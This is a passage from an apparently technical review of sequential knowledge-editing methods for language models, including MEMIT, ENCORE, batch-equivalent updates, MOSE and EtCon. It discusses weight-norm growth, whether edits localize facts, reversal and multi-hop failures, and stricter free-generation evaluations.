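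Later modules rescale the residual stream before reading it, so if a few of the vectors added to it become very long, the rest become small by comparison. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" because it helps the edited layers override the old answer. But the vectors also grew on Wikipedia passages unrelated to the edits, so the growth obscures information that the model needs for other tasks.

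### Limiting both stages

To slow this growth, they add a penalty on the size of the change to MEMIT's objective, which leads to

$$\Delta=RK_1^{T}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{T}+\lambda_nI)^{-1}$$

The new term, $\lambda_nI$, is the same kind of size limit that AlphaEdit uses. A method called ENCORE combines this term with early stopping. The table shows efficacy, generalization, specificity and fluency after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

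| Method | Llama 2 | Fluency | Llama 3 | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 81.0 / 64.7 / 61.0 | 443 | 49.7 / 49.3 / 51.3 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 88.4 / 70.8 / 65.9 | 542 | 65.8 / 57.6 / 50.3 | 561 |
| With the size penalty | 90.9 / 81.3 / 59.7 | 540 | 85.7 / 77.1 / 58.5 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 92.6 / 82.6 / 60.4 | 560 | 88.8 / 78.2 / 60.1 | 524 |

On Llama 3, the two changes repaired different kinds of damage. The size penalty restored the edited facts but left the model's text as repetitive as before. Early stopping restored much of the fluency but far fewer of the facts.

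General abilities followed a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues tracked the average score on six tasks, including MMLU, sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. With plain MEMIT, the score declined well before 10,000 edits, and early stopping delayed the decline. On Llama 2, the size penalty alone preserved the score about as well as ENCORE, which combines the penalty with early stopping. On Llama 3, only ENCORE preserved it through all 10,000 edits.

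ENCORE's advantage is mainly in these abilities. EMMET with early stopping had slightly higher combined editing scores on both models (77.4 against 76.0 on Llama 2, and 74.4 against 73.7 on Llama 3). Adding the size penalty to EMMET or AlphaEdit helped much less than adding it to MEMIT.

### An update that matches batch editing

Limiting each update slows the accumulation of errors but doesn't remove its cause. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues ask what the weights should be after $t$ edits, and answer that they should be the same as if all $t$ edits had gone into the original model in one batch. By MEMIT's formula, the total change would then be

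$$\Delta_{1:t}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_ik_i^{T}\Big)A_t^{-1},\qquad A_t=C_0+\sum_{i=1}^{t}k_ik_i^{T}$$

An editor can reach this result one fact at a time. Given the total change so far, $\Delta_{1:t-1}$, the next step is to add

$$(r_t-\Delta_{1:t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}A_t^{-1}$$

Here, $r_t$ is the residual measured on the original model, and $\Delta_{1:t-1}k_t$ is what earlier edits have added to the new subject's output. Suppose that editing a fact about the iPhone has accidentally shifted the iPad's output. The ordinary search starts from the shifted output and adds a new change to it. The batch-equivalent update first subtracts the accidental shift, because its target is fixed by the original model.

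Liu and colleagues use this to compare three kinds of sequential editing. Assuming that keys and residuals have limited length and that the keys cover every direction, they derive an upper bound on how fast the weights can grow. The difference appears in a one-dimensional case where every key equals 1, $C_0=1$, and the requested change is 1 for every edit.

| Type of update | Added at edit $t$ | Bound on weight growth | Example: total change after 100 edits | After 10,000 edits |
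|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | $r_tk_t^{T}(C_0+k_tk_t^{T})^{-1}$ | Linear | 50 | 5,000 |
| Protects earlier keys | $r_tk_t^{T}A_t^{-1}$ | Logarithmic | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Matches batch editing | $(r_t-\Delta_{1:t-1}k_t)k_t^{T}A_t^{-1}$ | Constant | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The example is extreme because the key and the requested change are the same in every edit, and the first two methods keep adding that change. But it shows why protecting earlier edits also helps preserve a model's general abilities. Each protected key makes $A_t$ larger, which makes later updates smaller, so the protection also acts as a penalty on update size that gets stronger with every edit. ENCORE's penalty stays the same, so in this analysis it lowers the slope of the bound, but the bound remains linear.

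The theory explains the slow growth of the weights better than the model's collapse. Liu and colleagues point out that when a model is close to failing, the keys and residuals grow with the weights, so the limits the theory assumes for them no longer hold. Taking both from the original model, as the batch-equivalent method does, prevents this feedback. Both Liu and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues found that the weight norm rises overall. Gupta and colleagues reported that it always rises, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it can drop sharply from one single edit to the next, especially in GPT-J.

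### How well the batch-equivalent update works

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 single CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT. Between the 1,000th and the 10,000th edit, efficacy by accuracy fell from 98.8% to 91.3% and generalization from 54.4% to 49.0%. The norm of the first edited matrix rose by 25%, and the norms of the others rose less.

The differences between methods are clearest after thousands of edits. On Llama 3, batch-equivalent MEMIT and HSE, an earlier method that also takes past edits into account, both had 99.3% efficacy after 300 CounterFact edits. After 6,000, HSE had fallen to 64.6% and batch-equivalent MEMIT to 96.4%. On zsRE, the two were still equal after 6,000 edits. Four other methods, including RECT and PRUNE, trim or project each update after calculating it. When applied to a version of AlphaEdit that doesn't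 protect earlier edits, they delayed its failure by only a few hundred edits.

The exact match with batch editing holds only if each layer is edited independently. In MEMIT's usual loop, a change to layer 4 alters the keys in layer 5, so the stored sums become outdated. Liu and colleagues tested the loop on Qwen3 with 10,000 CounterFact edits. The theory relies on targets from the original model, but efficacy was 89.7% with those targets and 93.8% with targets from the current model, compared with 92.1% for a true batch.

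Rounding errors also contribute to the degradation. The fastest version of the algorithm updates the inverse of $A_t$ step by step and takes about 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama 3, compared with 16 for MEMIT. But on Qwen3, its efficacy after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 81.2%. Reaching the batch result of 91.3% required keeping the two sums and recalculating the weights from the original matrix at every step.

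### Rotating the weights instead of adding to them

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, avoid norm growth by a different route. Their method, MOSE, multiplies $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which can rotate or reflect vectors but never changes their length. It chooses $Q$ to minimise

$$\lambda\,\|QWK_0-WK_0\|_F^2+\|QWK_1-V_1\|_F^2\quad\text{such that}\quad Q^{T}Q=I$$

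This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a closed-form solution. The matrix $X=[\sqrt{\lambda}\,WK_0,\;WK_1]$ holds the current outputs side by side, and $Y=[\sqrt{\lambda}\,WK_0,\;V_1]$ holds the desired ones. If the singular value decomposition of $YX^T$ is $USZ^T$, then the solution is $Q=UZ^T$.

Because $Q$ preserves length, the norm and condition number of $W$ stay the same after any number of edits. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of $W$, and it measures how unevenly the matrix stretches different inputs.

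A rotation can't change an output's length, so it can reach a target exactly only if the target is as long as the current value. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the current value is $(1,1)$ and the target is $(1,3)$. The closest that any rotation can get is about $(0.45,1.34)$, which has the right direction but less than half the target's length. $Q$ also acts on outputs regardless of their keys, so if two subjects had the same output, an edit would change both in the same way, even if their keys had nothing in common.

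A stable norm also doesn't show that a model is intact. Xu and colleagues illustrate the stability of their method, MOSE, by multiplying a matrix by random orthogonal matrices, which leaves its norm and condition number unchanged. But a random rotation would scramble every output. MOSE preserves knowledge because its objective keeps the orthogonal matrix $Q$ close to the identity on old outputs, and the stable norm is an additional benefit.

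These are the results after 4,000 single CounterFact edits, given as efficacy, generalization and specificity:

| Method | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| PRUNE | 78.9 / 71.4 / 57.6 | 81.2 / 78.6 / 68.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.2 / 82.6 / 78.3 | 95.2 / 92.4 / 84.2 |
| MOSE | 98.9 / 98.6 / 89.7 | 99.8 / 99.0 / 91.0 |

MOSE also chooses the layers for each fact, editing the most suitable layer and its two neighbours. This improved its results in a separate test, so the rotation doesn't explain all of its lead over AlphaEdit. The AlphaEdit figures conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 after about 2,000 single edits. Differences in setup between papers can evidently affect results more than differences between methods.

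### How many edits can a model take?

The table lists how far each method got before general abilities collapsed or the test ended.

| Method | Model | Edits | Edits per update | Measure of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, original program | GPT-J | 100 to 1,000 | 1 | Four language tasks, which collapsed |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | About 1,400 | 1 | The same four tasks |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 | About 5,000 | 100 | Several tasks, which then declined |
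| MOSE | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 13B | 4,000 (end of test) | 1 | Four tasks, with about 96% of ability kept overall |
| ENCORE | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 10,000 (end of test) | 100 | Average of six tasks, with no noticeable loss |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | Qwen3 8B | 10,000 (end of test) | 1 | Four tasks, at most 3 points below their level at 1,000 edits |

Making 10,000 edits in batches of 100 takes only 100 weight updates, while making them one at a time takes 10,000, so the batch-equivalent result is the more demanding of the two at that scale.

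The measures are also fairly coarse. For batch-equivalent MEMIT, the MMLU score fell from 72.5% to 70.5% and language inference from 83.5% to 80.5%, while sentiment and grammar judgements changed by less than two points. All these scores are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 questions per task. At that size, a three-point drop would be six questions. Most of the tasks in these studies ask for a short answer or a label, and a model could pass them while writing worse long texts or losing obscure facts.

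Methods that store edits outside the weights avoid this kind of decline, but the edits often fail on reworded prompts. Liu and colleagues found that after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with GRACE, which looks up edits in a separate store, the model answered every original prompt correctly but only 13.8% of the paraphrases. With batch-equivalent AlphaEdit, it answered 92.5% of the original prompts and 71.4% of the paraphrases correctly, with almost the same specificity.

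## What has the model learned after a successful edit?

Suppose an edit passes the usual tests: the model outputs Honda when asked who produces the iPad, even when the question is reworded, and still outputs Apple for the iPhone. These results don't show that the edited layer used to hold the old fact and now holds the new one. An edit can work in a layer that never held the old fact, and the model may not apply the new fact to much beyond questions that resemble the test prompts.

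### Did the edited layer hold the old fact?

Meng and colleagues used ROME to test what causal tracing had suggested about the middle MLPs. They edited GPT-2 XL at each combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalization was highest at layer 18, close to layer 15, where tracing had found a strong effect. They concluded that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

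However, this comparison uses averages over many facts. If the model stores each fact in particular layers, an edit should work best in the layers that store that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit them at nine layers. They scored each edit by the increase in the new object's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

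At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was −0.13. Facts with larger tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. The correlation was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in the scores for tracing to explain. The large share explained by the choice of layer must therefore come mostly from failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got the same result for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and with GPT-2 XL, zsRE and other editing methods. They also designed an editing task that closely resembles tracing, in which the edited model must give the true answer despite noise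 in the subject's tokens. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

The two stages of an edit show how both findings can hold. In the Optimization stage, any vector that makes the later layers output "Honda" will do, even if it has to outweigh something in those layers that still favours "Apple". The Spread stage can then write this vector into a matrix that never held the old fact, so the edit overrides that fact but does not necessarily remove it. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 is poor evidence that layer 18 held the original fact.

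Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. In one example, the best edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the full model for the desired behaviour.

Later results are mixed on whether tracing predicts which layers are best to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares tracing with trial edits in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers well beyond those with the strongest tracing effects. In models that process speech, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better and more specific edits at layers and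 words with stronger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds a modest advantage for editing the traced layers in Gemma 3. On one of its two generalization measures, editing those layers scored 75.0%, compared with 70.9% for the last three layers and 76.3% for layers chosen separately for each input.

Most of this evidence concerns which layers work best overall, so it doesn't contradict the result for individual facts. Tracing a single fact may not give a stable answer. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the location of the Eiffel Tower traced to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording, but an edit has to work for all three wordings. Tracing therefore seems useful for choosing a token position and a broad range of layers, but trial edits are a better guide to the exact layer.

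### Facts that work in only one direction

After an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain, a model may complete "The capital of Spain is" correctly and still fail on "Hartford is the capital of". *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced BAKE, a benchmark for such reversed questions, and most editing methods did very badly on it. Putting the new fact in the prompt helped to some extent, but it has to be repeated in every conversation. Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary training has the same weakness, since models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about "B is A".

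This failure is likely in a locate-and-edit method because the edit acts on Spain's key, while the reversed question contains Hartford's. A better target for Spain can't help, because the model doesn't produce that target when it processes "Hartford". A more precise weight update would transfer even less of the change to Hartford. The direct fix is a second edit with its own key and target.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a method called Multi-View Edit, which installs keys from both sides of a statement. Diffusion models can predict either end of a sentence from the other, but an update fitted to one key can still fail on the reversed question. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) looks for the cause of this failure in how a model represents relations. If that is right, a lasting repair would have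 to come from training rather than from either stage of an edit.

A missing reversal isn't always a mistake, though. Honda makes many things, so a model could sensibly leave the iPad out of its answer to "What does Honda make?"

### Questions that take two steps

In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked a model with the Hartford edit for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship. It still answered "Madrid". The word "Spain" doesn't appear in the question, so the model has to infer it.

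They used the logit lens, which decodes a hidden state into words as if the remaining layers didn't exist, to find out where this happens in unedited GPT-J. At the last token of two-step questions, the unstated subject ("Spain") was most visible in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. This sequence didn't appear when the question named Spain. They then suppressed the unstated subject in the outputs of individual MLPs. In layers 17 to 21, this also weakened the final answer, whereas suppressing an unrelated word had almost no effect.

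A weakness of the suppression test is that "Spain" and "Madrid" probably have similar output vectors, so removing one may directly remove part of the other. Suppressing an unrelated word doesn't control for this. The order in which the two words appear is better evidence. Together, the results suggest GPT-J looks up the capital in deeper MLPs, at the end of the question. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of this model, at the word "Spain", so the deeper layers still return "Madrid".

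Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second edit in their method, IFMET. It builds a two-step prompt for each new fact and uses it to edit the deeper MLPs as well. They report a significant improvement on multi-step questions. As with reversed questions, improving the first edit would not have been enough, because a second key and target were missing.

A different problem arises when the edited fact is the first step of a two-step question. Suppose an edit makes Mark Twain the author of *Paradiso*, and the question is which country the author of *Paradiso* is a citizen of. The prompt names *Paradiso*, so the edited layers return the new vector. But the Optimization stage only tests whether this vector makes the model output "Mark Twain", not whether later layers can use it to find the author's citizenship. A better target vector could help, for example one found by including some two-step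 questions in the loss.

### When the old answer comes back

If an edit only overrides the old fact, the right context might bring that fact back. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing. In its example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited Llama 3 answers correctly, but when the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", it says "Joe Biden" again.

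They put three kinds of text before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object's name repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often edited models gave the old answer to CounterFact prompts with this text added. Without it, efficacy was about 95% or higher in all these tests.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: summary / repetition / question | Qwen2.5 14B: summary / repetition / question |
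|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% / 61.7% / 38.4% | 59.5% / 48.7% / 68.5% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% / 40.2% / 37.2% | 74.2% / 79.5% / 66.3% |
| PMET | 70.3% / 66.7% / 39.3% | 75.8% / 73.7% / 65.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% / 68.2% / 34.5% | 72.6% / 68.0% / 55.4% |

These figures don't estimate how often an ordinary edit fails in this way, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases where the old answer had come back after at least one edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. This selection should make ROME and MEMIT look worse than PMET and AlphaEdit, which weren't used in it. Yet PMET and AlphaEdit did worse on Llama 3 with the summary and the repeated name, so their weakness is probably real.

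Language models also tend to repeat names from the prompt, so some of the reversions, especially those after a repeated name, may be copying rather than recall of the old fact. A control that puts a different wrong name in the same place would help separate the two.

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues copied hidden states from a run with the added text into a run without it. They found that at the subject's last token, in the earlier layers, the added text made the new answer less visible but did little to strengthen the old one. At the end of the prompt, in the later layers, the old answer overtook the new one, partly because of certain attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module).

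They then zeroed the outputs of the most suspicious heads. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new one's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer remained more probable than the new one on average in all six combinations of model and method, so these heads account for only part of the problem.

Xie and colleagues also claim that the heads' output matrices contain the old knowledge, but the evidence is weaker. They selected the directions in each matrix whose removal most reduced the old answer, then found that these directions decoded to the old answer far more often than to the new one. Selecting directions this way already made that result likely. A head that only copies "Joe Biden" from the added text could pass the same test.

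The two effects would need different repairs. A key that varies less with the preceding text could help at the subject, and so could a target search whose prefixes mention the old object. But neither stage of ROME or MEMIT changes the attention heads. A stronger target might outweigh their effect, but it would do more damage to other facts. Xie and colleagues do not settle on a remedy.

### Letting the model write its own answer

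Even without misleading context, the usual tests can make an edit look more useful than it is. Many of them use teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes as giving the model the question and the correct answer together and predicting all the answer's tokens in one pass. For example, the test may supply "Horacio" and check whether the model predicts "Coppola", even if in real use the model would have started with a different name and continued from that.

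In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and used editing to correct a model's wrong answers. When Llama 2 wrote its answers freely after a single edit, six editing methods averaged 38.5% accuracy, compared with about 96% in conventional tests. GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), which store edits in added components, lowered this average. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

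The drop on older datasets was smaller. On Llama 3, ROME's efficacy fell from 99.9% to 87.7% on CounterFact and from 99.6% to 82.0% on zsRE. MEMIT's results were similar.

Yang and colleagues also changed the test conditions separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3. In the ordered results, the score falls as the test becomes more realistic. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

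| Test condition | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, correct answer tokens supplied | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Instructions placed before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Answer runs until the model stops naturally | 55.6% | 52.9% |

(The last row should match the paper's main results for Llama 3 on QAEdit, which are 69.1% for ROME and 64.9% for MEMIT. The gap is too large for chance in a sample of this size, so some other setting probably differed.)

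Conventional tests cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. The last change, removing this cutoff, lowers the score the most, more than removing teacher forcing does. Edited models then often repeated the answer or added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of these models had learned the new fact but couldn't stop after stating it, so the final score reflects both missing knowledge and poor control of the answer's length.

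A better target might fix part of this. The Optimization stage makes the new object's tokens likely but doesn't constrain what follows them, and the weight update can't correct that because it only reproduces the target it receives. Adding a full stop or an end-of-text token to the desired answer would train the target to end the answer as well.

After 1,000 edits made one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models tested answered more than 0.2% of the QAEdit questions correctly. The choice of test matters less here, because accuracy was no higher than 11.4% even on the conventional test. Later work such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) has added free generation to the usual measures.

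### Training the model to use the new fact

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap in *EtCon* with more training after the edit. EtCon's two stages are different from the Optimization and Spread stages. EtCon's first stage fine-tunes selected MLP layers on reasoning the model wrote itself, with the new answer put at the end, and limits how far each step can change the model's predictions.

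The second stage, consolidation, uses a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program scores them for correctness, format, brevity and consistency. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

The consolidation stage also works on other methods' edits. After a series of zsRE edits to Llama 3 with AlphaEdit, it raised efficacy under free generation from 18.7% to 50.4%. The same training on the unedited model raised efficacy only from 2.8% to 5.2%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, so AlphaEdit must have made the model give many of the new answers sometimes, but not reliably.

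The table shows efficacy, generalization and specificity for Llama 3 after 1,000 single edits, with free generation and GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.8 / 2.4 / 38.6 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 31.8 | 12.7 / 12.5 / 44.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 / 14.0 / 6.3 | 61.0 / 43.8 / 16.1 | 18.2 / 14.9 / 7.5 |
| EtCon | 73.5 / 63.1 / 30.2 | 67.1 / 53.4 / 24.2 | 70.7 / 62.7 / 33.6 |

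EtCon's lead over AlphaEdit is large on two datasets but only six points of efficacy on CounterFact. The comparison also favours EtCon because, as Li and colleagues describe it, consolidation revisits the edits after the first stage, whereas AlphaEdit writes each fact once. EtCon's efficacy on zsRE fell to 58.2% after 3,000 edits.

Most of EtCon's efficacy comes from its consolidation stage. The first stage alone reached only 3.3% efficacy on CounterFact. The choice of rewards also mattered. Without the reward for brevity, the model learned to score well by giving both the old and the new answer, and generalization fell from 53.4% to 22.4%. Without the reward for consistency, it often gave the new answer and then immediately retracted it.

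The improvement carries over only partly to multi-step questions. After EtCon, the model correctly answered 54.1% of questions about the edited facts themselves, 24.2% of two-step questions and 14.6% of three-step questions. After AlphaEdit, the scores were 20.4%, 13.9% and 11.3%. Before editing, the model had answered 69.1% of the two-step questions correctly, judged by the old facts. A model that gets the edited fact itself wrong is unlikely to reason correctly with it, so the deeper layers are not the only cause of the low multi-step scores.

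Consolidation is a third kind of repair, separate from improving the target or the closed-form weight update. It can't restore a model that editing has already broken. AlphaEdit broke Qwen2.5 on QAEdit, and efficacy was zero both before and after consolidation.

### Damage to related entities

Some facts are part of a larger structure, so changing one affects others. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in an artificial world where every consequence is known. Its 2,048 numbered entities are arranged in a circle in three different orders. In each order, eight relations link an entity to those one to four places away in either direction. Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these links, and its internal representations of the entities formed rings like those in the data.

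Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change single facts, such as which entity comes after entity 1. The edits distorted the representations of many other entities, sometimes destroying the ring. They call this distortion representation shattering. The model also became worse at recalling other facts and at combining relations. The damage was greater when the new neighbour was further around the circle from the old one. They saw similar distortion in Llama and Mamba models when they edited facts about naturally cyclic things, such as the days of the week.

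The effect of distance is consistent with ROME's formula if more distant neighbours need longer residuals, since longer residuals disturb other keys more. A shorter residual or a stricter weight update might reduce the distortion. But a two-layer model has little capacity to absorb any edit, so the experiment is better evidence of a possible mechanism than of how much damage to expect in a large model.

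Part of the problem is that the request itself can be incomplete. If entity 1 gets a new neighbour while all the other links stay the same, the facts contradict each other, and no arrangement in a circle can fit them. Real edits can be just as incomplete. Nishi and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller the most valuable player of the 1998 basketball season instead of Michael Jordan. The edit doesn't specify whether Jordan's team missed the finals or Miller played for it. A better target or weight update can't settle this, because someone first has to decide which other facts should change.
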